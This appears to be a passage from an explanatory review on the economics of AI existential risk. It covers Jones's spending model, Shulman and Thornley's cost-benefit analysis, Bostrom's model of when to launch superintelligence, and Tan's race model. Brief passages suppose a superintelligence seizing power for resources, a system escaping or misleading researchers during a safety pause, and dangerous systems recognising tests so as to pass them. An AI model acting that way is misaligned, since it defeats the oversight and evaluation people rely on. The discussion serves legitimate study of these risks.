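Jones also drew ten million random combinations of assumptions, with the risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65% of the draws and zero in 33%. The zeros came from draws in which the risk was very low, spending could do little to reduce it, or both. When he raised the maximum risk to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the zeros fell to about 13% of draws.

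### A mismatch between years and decades

The 15.8% figure fails the test in Jones's opening calculation. Spending 1.58 years of GDP comes to about $134,000 per person and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. At $100,000 per percentage point, that reduction is worth about $33,000. The policy therefore costs about $40 million per expected life saved, four times the value Jones puts on a life.

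The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The model counts income and spending in ten-year periods, so one unit of spending is a decade of GDP. But Jones enters the value of a life as 180 of these units, when it is 180 *years* of consumption. A life therefore counts ten times too much relative to the cost of saving it. The 1.8% in the short example has a similar problem, because it is correct only for spending in a single year. Over a decade, the same $1,000 comes to $100 a year, or about 0.18% of consumption.

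If we measure everything in years and keep the other assumptions, the best baseline spending is zero, because even the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety. By a rough calculation, around four-fifths of the random draws would also give zero. Spending becomes worthwhile when the risk exceeds about 2.4%. At 5%, the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the best amount is about 8% of GDP a year. Very large budgets can therefore still make sense for people alive today, but only if the risk is higher or the spending more effective than in Jones's baseline.

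### The least-known input

Even in Jones's original equations, the best share of GDP to spend is very sensitive to how effective the spending is. If spending a year's GDP would remove 20% of the removable risk, the best share is 7.2%, but if it would remove only 15%, the best share is zero. The drop is so steep because each dollar achieves less than the one before, so no spending is worthwhile unless the first dollar is, and once the first dollar is clearly worthwhile, many more are too. If spending is very effective, the best share falls again, because a smaller budget removes most of the danger.

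No data support the baseline figure. In slides from August 2025, Jones describes it as spending a year's GDP to reduce the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At that rate, the first $100 billion would lower the risk by about 0.001 percentage points and save some 3,800 American lives on average, at $26 million each. Benjamin Todd estimated, in a figure Tarsney used, that $100 billion could lower the risk by a full percentage point, which would save 3.4 million American lives at about $30,000 each. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 900, so the choice between them matters far more than whether the risk is 1% or 5%.

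Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, notes that nobody has yet measured how far safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe. Gan's model assumes that a laboratory putting all its computing power into safety research would need 2.9 months to halve the danger from a given system, a figure fitted to the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. In the model, a regulator can promise both a monthly limit on risk and a delay of no more than a year only if the true productivity of safety research is at least 57% of the fitted value.

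It is also unclear what the money would buy. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, points out in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how fast AI develops. Lashkari put all American investment in AI at about 1% of GDP, a small fraction of Jones's baseline budget for safety alone. The economist Joshua Gans argues in *i think we will be ok* that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI down dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable. If Gans is right, reducing the risk would mainly mean giving up growth and medical progress, a loss that Jones's model leaves out.

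Gans also doubts that a superintelligence would be dangerous, reasoning that people will not threaten one that makes them rich, so it will have no need to kill them in self-defence. But a system might also take power because it wanted the resources. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) likewise objects that Jones assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people and does not examine what it would gain by doing so. Jones's model can accommodate both objections with a lower estimate of the risk.

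### Covid-19 and asteroids

Jones begins by comparing AI risk to the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of its people. Many experts put the risk from AI at 0.3% or higher, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable.

The comparison shows that a rich society will accept a large economic loss when many lives are in danger, but it is a poor guide to how large that loss should be. The 0.3% died despite the lost output, so to judge whether losing the 4% was worthwhile, we would need to know how many more people would have died otherwise. Jones himself says there is little reason to think that 4% was the best amount, and that the pandemic was short, whereas his AI budget would continue for a decade. The threat from AI is also speculative and the remedy uncertain, while people could see who was dying of Covid-19 and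 knew that staying at home would help.

The economist Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones's paper, adds that people who stayed at home mostly protected themselves, and that governments that bought vaccines could give them to their own citizens first. Nobody can keep protection from extinction to themselves. Chevalier thinks asteroid defence is a closer parallel. On her rough figures, the United States spent at most $3 billion on a programme that lowered each American's risk of dying in an impact by 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. With 340 million people, that saves about 4,000 lives on average, at roughly $750,000 each. This is a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's method would allow for a life ten years from now.

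If more money would have bought safety at the same price, the government spent far too little by Jones's standard. But the low price might only mean that the first measures were cheap and the next ones would cost much more. Chevalier allows for this possibility but still thinks spending is low. One explanation she gives is that the public finds small probabilities hard to judge. Another is that people may not value preventing extinction the way Jones calculates it, by adding up the value each person places on their own survival. Past spending doesn't determine what a government ought to spend, but it makes a budget of several percent of GDP look politically unlikely.

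### Ordinary cost–benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion to Jones, but with a much smaller budget. They argue that a democracy cannot base its policy on the enormous number of future lives, because voters would not accept the extreme costs it would have to impose on them for tiny reductions in risk. They think it doesn't need to, because the cost–benefit analysis American agencies already use for road safety and pollution justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes.

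They consider a set of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume the measures would lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so the measures would save about 181,500 of 330 million Americans on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest official value, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. They discount this by 7% a year for ten years, as if all the benefit came at the end, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of that goes to Americans who are already alive. With less cautious inputs (a risk reduction of half a percentage point, $11.8 million a life and a 3% discount rate), the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

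This spending would save lives at about $2.2 million each before discounting, which is much better value than Jones's baseline. But the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk is again an assumption. Shulman and Thornley support it by imagining many worlds like ours and judging that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. Also, most of the money would go to pandemic protection, such as vaccines and wastewater monitoring, and at most $10 billion to AI. The example is therefore a good argument for spending billions of dollars on AI safety, but hardly for spending trillions.

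They also argue that a government guided by this analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much as one that put future generations first. The analysis would justify the most effective measures, and each further measure achieves less because earlier ones have removed part of the danger. The main exceptions are refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation, which do little for most people alive today. Even these could get $1.65 billion a year if Americans cared enough about the far future to give an average of $5 each annually.

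### How much risk could faster growth justify?

The spending paper takes the development of AI as given. In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), Jones asked whether people should develop AI at all if it might make them rich or kill them. In the simplest version, AI raises consumption by 10% a year, but every year of using it carries a 1% risk of extinction. A year of life for an American is worth about $250,000, or six times a year's consumption, so a 1% risk of losing it is as bad as losing 6% of consumption. The 10% gain is larger than that loss, so people should go ahead. If the annual risk is 2%, the loss is 12% and they should stop at once.

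As in Aschenbrenner's model of growth, people value safety more as they get richer, so a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption. They should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon that happens depends on *γ* (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. If *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and people should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times as rich and accepting a one in three chance of extinction. If *γ* is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the last, so well-being has an upper limit, and people should stop after four and a half years, having become 57% richer at a total risk of about 4%.

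In a second version, the risk of extinction occurs only once, at the start. The table gives the largest chance of extinction worth accepting in order to have AI, if consumption would grow by 2% a year without it.

| Value of *γ* | Growth of 10% a year | Unlimited consumption at once | Growth of 10% a year, and death rates halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
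| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When *γ* is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies little risk, because most people in a rich country already have the things that matter most to them. Longer life doesn't lose value as quickly as consumption does, and for one person, a lower chance of dying from cancer can make up for a higher chance of dying because of AI. Jones's model treats a 10% chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population, though he admits that many people see the chance of extinction as worse.

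The right value of *γ* is disputed. Lashkari cites studies in which the value of a statistical life rises by 5% to 10% when income rises by 10%. In Jones's model, that implies a *γ* between about 0.3 and 0.8, whereas a *γ* of 2 would imply that this value rises by about 22%. If the studies' estimates also held at much higher incomes, they would justify even larger gambles than the first row of the table shows. But the studies compare people at today's incomes, so they provide little evidence of how someone 55 times as rich would value another doubling of income.

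Giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk towards zero if AI brings only wealth, since there is more to lose. If AI also lengthens lives, the acceptable risk can exceed 90%, because every later generation would benefit. In a simpler example, a fixed number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans. This doubles the population, so someone who adds up everyone's welfare would accept a 50% chance of extinction.

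These results depend on the choice being between AI now and no AI ever. If medicine could lengthen lives almost as much without AI, only more slowly, the gamble would be far less attractive. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds growth from other sources and the option of pausing for safety research, and finds a weaker case for accepting high risks. Bostrom (2026) calculates how long such a pause should last. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that the gains may come late, because growth cannot speed up much until AI can do nearly every task that production depends on. Harm may come sooner, because a criminal needs to defeat only one safeguard, such as the security of a virology laboratory.

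### Spending in 2026

Jones told Dave Gilson (2026), who writes for Stanford's business school, that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year. *Future-proofing*, a New York Times column reprinted by DT Next, gives an estimate of a little over $100 million for worldwide spending on existential risk from AI in 2024. Spending has grown since then. The entries in the *ai safety funder bulletin*, a list of the main charitable funders, add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and about $1.8 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the 2026 total. Many of the entries are guesses and some money may be counted twice, but even the full $1.8 billion is only about 0.6% of Jones's $310 billion.

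The list leaves out government spending and what AI companies spend on their own safety research. One government programme, the Alignment Project of Britain's AI Security Institute, has £27 million, some of it from companies and charities. The companies' budgets are probably larger, but there is no reliable total. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan assumes that a leading laboratory devotes 5% of its computing power to safety. OpenAI pledged in 2023 to use 20% of the computing power it had secured by then for research on aligning superintelligence. A group of leading researchers has called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

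Jones's model has a single decision-maker who pays for safety and receives all the benefit, unlike companies and countries. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when the market is large enough, firms will race to build human-level AI even if they expect to lose by it on average. Jones suggests a tax on AI chips to pay for safety research, but a country that taxed its own industry would bear the whole cost and get only part of the benefit. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so roughly 96% of the lives saved by preventing extinction would be in other countries. Shulman and Thornley consider a $1 trillion programme that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, the United States should not pay for it alone, but a group of countries sharing the cost should.

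## Bostrom's 2026 calculation of when to launch superintelligence

Besides spending money on safety, developers could wait while researchers make AI less dangerous, but people would go on dying of diseases that a successful superintelligence might cure. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom calculates what length of wait would be best for people now alive. Unlike his arguments of 2003 and 2013, the calculation gives no weight to future generations.

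About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and disease. Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette because someone who declines to play is safe.

### Now or never

In the simplest version, the only choice is between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left, which Bostrom gets by subtracting the median age of the world's population (a little over 30) from life expectancy at birth (about 73) and rounding. He supposes that with superintelligence, medicine could give everyone the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, which is 0.05% to 0.08% a year. At a rate of 0.07% that never rose with age, people would live about 1,400 more years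 on average (1/0.0007).

Let *x* be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching increases life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%.

Bostrom calls the 1,400-year figure conservative because superintelligence might also prevent many of the accidents, infections and suicides that kill young people. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would fall to 33%, or to 67% if life also became twice as good.

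The calculation assumes that everyone gets the treatment. If only one person in ten did, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years and the limit would still be 77%, but the other nine would risk their lives without getting the treatment. The calculation also treats death as the worst outcome. Several readers objected that a superintelligence, or the people who controlled it, could keep others alive in permanent misery. Even a small chance of that could lower the limit considerably. On the other hand, Bostrom thinks a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so the probability of extinction, *x*, could be lower than the probability of misalignment.

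### How long to wait

The choice is not really between now and never, because safety research can lower the risk in the meantime. In Bostrom's timing model, people die at a constant rate *m*₀ = 1/40 per year before the launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The risk of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and falls at a continuous rate *r*, so after *t* years it is *p*₀ × e^(−*rt*). A launch at time *t* gives the average person a life expectancy of

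(1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁.

The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by 1,400 years.

To find the best moment, compare the benefit and cost of waiting slightly longer when the risk is *p*. Safety research lowers the risk at a rate of *r* × *p* per year, and people also enjoy a little more of their present lives, which is worth *m*₁ as a fraction of the 1,400-year prize. But they die at a rate of *m*₀, and each death loses a 1 − *p* chance of the prize. The two sides balance when

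*r* × *p* + *m*₁ = *m*₀ × (1 − *p*),

so the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

Suppose that the risk is 50% today and that research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. Then *r* is −ln(0.9), or 0.105, and the target is

(0.025 − 0.0007)/(0.025 + 0.105) ≈ 19%.

In the model, the risk takes about 9.4 years to fall from 50% to 19%. About a fifth of the people alive today would have died by then, but waiting until then to launch would give an average life expectancy of about 910 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch.

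If research removes 50% of the risk each year, the target risk is 3.4% and the wait is 3.9 years. If it removes 1% a year, the target is 69%. The risk is already below that, so the best choice is to launch immediately.

| Risk removed per year | Risk today: 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
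| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

These are Bostrom's figures except for the 31.4 years, which follows from his formula. His own table has 14.3 years there, apparently a misprint.

If safety research progresses fast, the best wait before launch is short because the work is soon done. The wait is also short if progress is very slow, unless the initial risk is very high, because people would die during the delay while the risk barely fell. With an initial risk of 50%, the wait is longest, at 9.6 years, when research removes about 8% of the risk a year. The slow case is more disturbing because the reason to launch at once is that research is doing little to prevent a catastrophe.

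Assuming that people would live longer than 1,400 years after a successful launch changes the timing model's results little. Even if nobody ever died after such a launch, the target in the main example would rise only from 18.6% to 19.2%, because once the benefit is very large, the result depends on the chance of living to receive it. One reader thought the 1,400 years were arbitrary and that a million years would have made an immediate launch best in nearly every case. That is true only when the choice is between launching now and never launching.

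The death rate of 1/40, or 2.5% a year, matters much more, and it probably makes waiting look worse than it is. It would mean 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people. About 170,000 people actually die each day, which is 62 million a year, or 0.8%. The average person may have 40 years left, but most of the deaths will come late in that period, while in the model they are spread evenly from the start. The formula for the target still works if *m*₀ is the death rate at the time of the launch. If that rate is 1%, to allow for the ageing of the present population, the target in the main example falls from 19% to 8% and the best wait rises from 9 years to 17. With safety progress of 1% a year, the best choice changes from launching at once to waiting nearly eight years.

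The best date also differs from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that Bostrom hopes everyone will have, so launching this year rather than next would hardly improve her chance of a long life. In the main example, someone with a life expectancy of ten years should accept a 48% risk. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would mean launching earlier. He also considers the opposite view, that people who reach about 70 have had a full life and gain little from more years. He replies that old age seems unattractive mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure.

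### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

Bostrom then adds three refinements. The table shows how each changes the best wait when the initial risk is 50%. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Assumptions | 1% progress a year | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Future years count for 3% less per year | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
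| Life after the launch is twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| People are averse to risk | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

The highest acceptable risk of 97% in the choice between now and never assumes that people care as much about a year in the 30th century as about next year. If they discount future years at 3% a year, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 years today, and the 40 years that people already expect are worth 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the shorter one, instead of 35 times as much, and the highest acceptable risk falls to 44%.

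A better life after the launch shortens the best wait, but only up to a point. Even if that life were infinitely good, the best wait in the 10% column would still be 3.6 years, because a better life also gives people more reason to make the launch safer. A better life can also make discounting shorten the best wait instead of lengthening it. If life after the launch is twice as good, the best wait in that column is 9.2 years without discounting and 6.7 years with it, because people who discount the future want the better life sooner.

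Few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die immediately, so Bostrom's last refinement raises the total value of a life to the power of 0.74, a typical figure from studies of how people value extra years. Doubling a life then makes it only 1.67 times as valuable, which is too little to justify the coin toss. With all three refinements, the highest acceptable risk when choosing between launching now and never launching is about 61%.

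That is still a very high risk. A power of 0.74 describes how people choose between longer and shorter lives for themselves, probably assuming that their families and the rest of the world will carry on after they die. It may not describe how they feel about a gamble that could kill everyone at once.

### A pause at the end

Safety research will probably speed up once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study that system instead of practising on weaker ones, and can use its abilities in their work. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a slowdown as the easier problems run out.

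Suppose the risk is 20% when the system is ready. Research first removes risk at a rate of 90% a year, which halves it to 10% in about three and a half months. Over the next year, research removes half of the remaining risk, leaving 5%. After that, progress drops to 5% a year. In the basic model, waiting is worthwhile throughout the two fast periods. But when progress is only 5% a year, the target is 32%. The risk is already below that, so people should launch as soon as the slowdown begins, after a pause of about 1.3 years.

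In Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause is often a few months or a few years. If people could also choose how quickly to build the system, speeding up would be best in many of his scenarios, because researchers can use time better near the end of development. In one scenario, the system would normally take five years to build, but the best launch date is 1.3 years from now.

The advice to hurry depends on the burst of progress, for which Bostrom has no data, and on people being able to contain a dangerous system while they study it. If the system could escape or mislead the researchers during the pause, some of the risk would come before the launch, and rushing to build the system would bring that risk forward.

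Changes in the death rate during the pause could alter its best length. Weaker AI might help people make biological weapons or set off a war, which would make waiting more dangerous. A cure for ageing would make it safer. Bostrom imagines that people expect age-related decline to slow by 90% five years from now. Waiting 50 years would then lead to about as many deaths as waiting less than ten years does today.

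Some readers complained that he treats such a cure as a side case and gives no probability for it, though it would save many of the same lives without the risk of launching superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that better medicine for ageing would be a good reason to wait longer, but said that progress so far had been slow. The complaint is reasonable, because even a moderate chance of a cure within 20 years would give young people a strong reason to wait.

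Bostrom also models safety tests, assuming that the true risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers run a test each time they have removed another 20% of the risk. The probability that a system fails a test equals its risk, so a system with a risk of 80% has an 80% chance of failing. If researchers ran a test immediately, a pass would lower the average risk from 50% to about 20%, and a failure would raise it to about 80%.

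With tests like these, the best plan is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to keep working on it if it keeps failing, rather than to set a date in advance. Bostrom notes that the tests can identify terrible systems but can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. He adds that they are useful only if the people in charge will act on the results. He also assumes in the model that the most dangerous systems fail most often, which may not be true of systems that can recognise a test.

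Bostrom's advice is to build the system quickly, then be ready to slow down before putting it to full use, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He adds that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. A pause could come too early, drive the work into secret military projects, or turn into a permanent ban. Computers and algorithms could also keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively when it ends. In a note above the online version, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and says the companion analysis from an impersonal view may never appear.

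### The same formula for the whole future

A rough version of that analysis needs only two changes to the formula. This is an illustration, not Bostrom's calculation. On an impersonal view, what matters is whether humanity survives, so *m*₀ becomes the yearly risk of extinction from causes other than AI. Let it be 0.1%, as in the Stern review. Let *m*₁ be zero, on the assumption that a successful superintelligence would end all such risks. The target becomes

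0.001/(0.001 + 0.105) ≈ 0.9%,

and with an initial risk of 50% and progress of 10% a year, the best wait is about 38 years.

| Risk removed per year | Best wait for people now alive | Best wait on the impersonal view |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 170 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 38 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 8.4 years |

In the 10% row, waiting 38 years raises the chance of a good long-term future from 50% to about 95%. But in Bostrom's basic model, that wait lowers the life expectancy of people now alive to about 565 years, compared with 700 if superintelligence is launched at once. The ethical disagreement is largest when safety progress is slow and matters much less when it is fast, since both views then favour waiting several years.

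If other dangers posed a background extinction risk of 1% a year, the 38 years would fall to about 17. If superintelligence would not make humanity permanently safe, the benefit of launching it would be smaller, as in Thorstad's objection to the time of perils hypothesis.

Binder published a model of this kind in 2021, which Bostrom cites as one of the forerunners of his own. It compares the ongoing risk of extinction while humanity waits with the one-time risk of launching. The best time to launch is when the percentage by which the chance of success grows each year equals the annual risk of extinction from waiting. In the example, the chance of success is about 99% at the end of the wait. Another year of research would raise it by about 0.1%, and another year of waiting would carry a 0.1% risk of extinction.

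Few people hold either view in its pure form. One reader rebuilt Bostrom's model for people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for all future generations. In the main example, that sacrifice lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to nearly 20 and lowers the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%. Bostrom's short waits are therefore sensitive to even modest concern for future generations.

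### Objections to the choice of view

Critics asked why Bostrom had chosen the person-affecting view. One compared it to the outlook of a sociopath and argued that if earlier generations had gambled this way on faint hopes of immortality, humanity would probably have died out long ago.

Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view may be one part of a more complicated ethics, though he doesn't endorse it as the whole truth. He thinks it is useful to work out what each part implies. He added that governments usually act on an even narrower view, since they care relatively little about foreigners and even less about people in future millennia. The critic answered that governments plan to store nuclear waste safely for hundreds of years, and that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity ends.

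Bostrom is right that the exercise is legitimate, and the view isn't selfish, because it counts everyone alive equally. But this ethical choice alone can change the answer from launching immediately to waiting 170 years, and the paper's abstract names the view and then goes straight to conclusions about what is worth accepting.

Another reader used one of Bostrom's footnotes, which says that the risk can also stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. A deal that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% an average of 1,400 years would pass the simplest test, because the average over everyone is 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, slightly more than 40. Almost everyone would find this deal monstrous, yet a 97% risk of killing everyone seems even worse to anyone who cares at all about the future, because the deal leaves survivors who could have children.

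Bostrom replied that the simplest model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He also argued that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting technology progress, even if the expected results are the same. He added that the deal would leave people with extremely unequal lives.

The first reply corrects a common misreading, but the reader pointed out that the later models have the same problem with smaller numbers. Launching at a 19% risk corresponds to a deal that kills nearly one person in five. The distinction between killing and letting technology progress is a better defence, though it is weaker for the people who launch the system, because they would knowingly impose the risk on everyone else.

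Häggström objects that Bostrom does not discuss consent at all. Requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which even Häggström thinks may be too much, but he considers the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population a reasonable requirement. Bostrom told a reader with a similar worry that working out the consequences of a choice is separate from deciding who should make it. A patient has the final say about an operation and can still benefit from a calculation of the odds. This answer is fair but limited. The comparison with surgery makes the omission more noticeable, because surgeons normally need the patient's permission, and a launch would affect eight billion people who disagree.

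Häggström also thinks the models leave out most of what people want. He expects the average person would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the chance to live to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, but his guess is at least as plausible as the assumption that people try to maximise their expected years of healthy life.

Bostrom does consider people's concern for one another. Grandparents may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake, while the young may want to hurry for their grandparents' sake, so he expects the two to roughly cancel out. Häggström replies that this covers only people who are already alive. When a reader mentioned that people also want the world not to end, Bostrom said this wish belonged in the impersonal analysis he had set aside. Another reader doubted that the wish is very strong, citing a survey in which most people,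 when asked directly, did not consider extinction uniquely bad.

Häggström's last complaint is about how others will use the paper. He expects that Bostrom could answer any critic by saying he was only following one view to its conclusion, while powerful readers took that conclusion as advice. Häggström insists that researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first. When a reader raised the same danger, Bostrom accepted that it was plausible and said that staying "on message" was not his strength. This is a weak response to a foreseeable problem, especially as the impersonal analysis would probably recommend waiting much longer.

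### When rivals race

In all of these models, one decision-maker chooses the launch date. In reality, companies and governments choose for themselves, and some may accept more risk than others. Suppose a government sees a 1% chance each year that an enemy will destroy its country. If it uses that 1% in the formula instead of the 0.1% chance of human extinction, its target with 10% progress rises from 0.9% to nearly 9%. Research that lowered the risk of a launch from 10% to 8% could then prompt this government to launch long before doing so was in humanity's interest.

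Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals who each want to deploy human-level AI first. The leader pays a cost *I* and succeeds with probability *π*. Success brings a prize *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S*. Failure costs each side *D*, whoever caused it. The expected payoffs are

leader: (1 − *S*) × *πV* − (1 − *π*) × *D* − *I*

follower: *S* × *πV* − (1 − *π*) × *D*.

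The cost of catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a rival decides whether to lead or follow. For illustration, let the chance of success be 81%, as at the best launch date in Bostrom's main example. The prize is $5 trillion, the winner takes all of it, the system costs $1 trillion and a catastrophe costs each side $100 trillion. The leader expects to lose

0.19 × 100 + 1 − 0.81 × 5 = $15.95 trillion,

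and the follower expects to lose $19 trillion. Each side would rather deploy first, even though both would be much better off if nobody deployed.

Tan calls this the "suicide region". In the example, it runs from a prize of about $1.2 trillion, above which leading is better than following, to $24.7 trillion, above which the leader can expect to gain overall. Someone who counted both sides' losses would wait until the prize was worth $48 trillion. A worse catastrophe makes the region larger because it raises only the upper limit.

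The pressure to deploy first increases when each side believes it is the more cautious one. If each side thinks its own system has an 81% chance of being safe and its rival's only 71%, deploying first seems to save a further 0.10 × $100 trillion = $10 trillion. The worse the catastrophe would be, the stronger this motive becomes, so the people who fear AI most may feel the greatest need to win.

The result depends on the assumption that the other side is about to deploy anyway. If the other side would hold back when the leader does, the leader should compare its expected loss of $15.95 trillion with zero, and the size of the catastrophe matters again. Tan contrasts the model with one published in 2025 by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which covers the situation before a race begins. In that model, both sides can stably cooperate if the loss from a catastrophe is greater than the advantage of being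 first. Fear of disaster can therefore prevent a race but may not stop one that has reached its last stage.

Tan suggests two ways to change the payoffs. Under a liability rule, whoever deploys a system must first hand over a large deposit, and loses it if the system has no independent safety certificate. To make private decisions match the interests of both sides, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe, which Tan admits is impossible. A smaller deposit can still help, and in the example, an extra $20 trillion penalty for failure would be enough to make following better than leading.

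Alternatively, the rivals could agree to share the prize. If the follower were guaranteed 40% of it, neither side in the example would want to go first. But Tan assumes that the winner would dominate its rival in every field, and it isn't clear who could make such a winner keep its promise. Inspections would help both schemes and could calm the early part of a race, since each side would know that the other was not close to finishing. But near the end, the same information could cause a sprint.

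This is a serious difficulty for Bostrom's advice, because the pause he recommends would come just when the race is tightest. He hopes that a developer with a lead might use that lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are only a few months. In the earlier illustration, a lead of three and a half months would be long enough to cut the risk from 20% to 10%, but not for the further year of work needed to reach 5%.

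The rivals would have to stop together for that year. Bostrom thinks the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres were idle. Agreement would be easier if both governments expected to resume afterwards, but each would also have to believe that the other was not secretly using the pause to get ahead.
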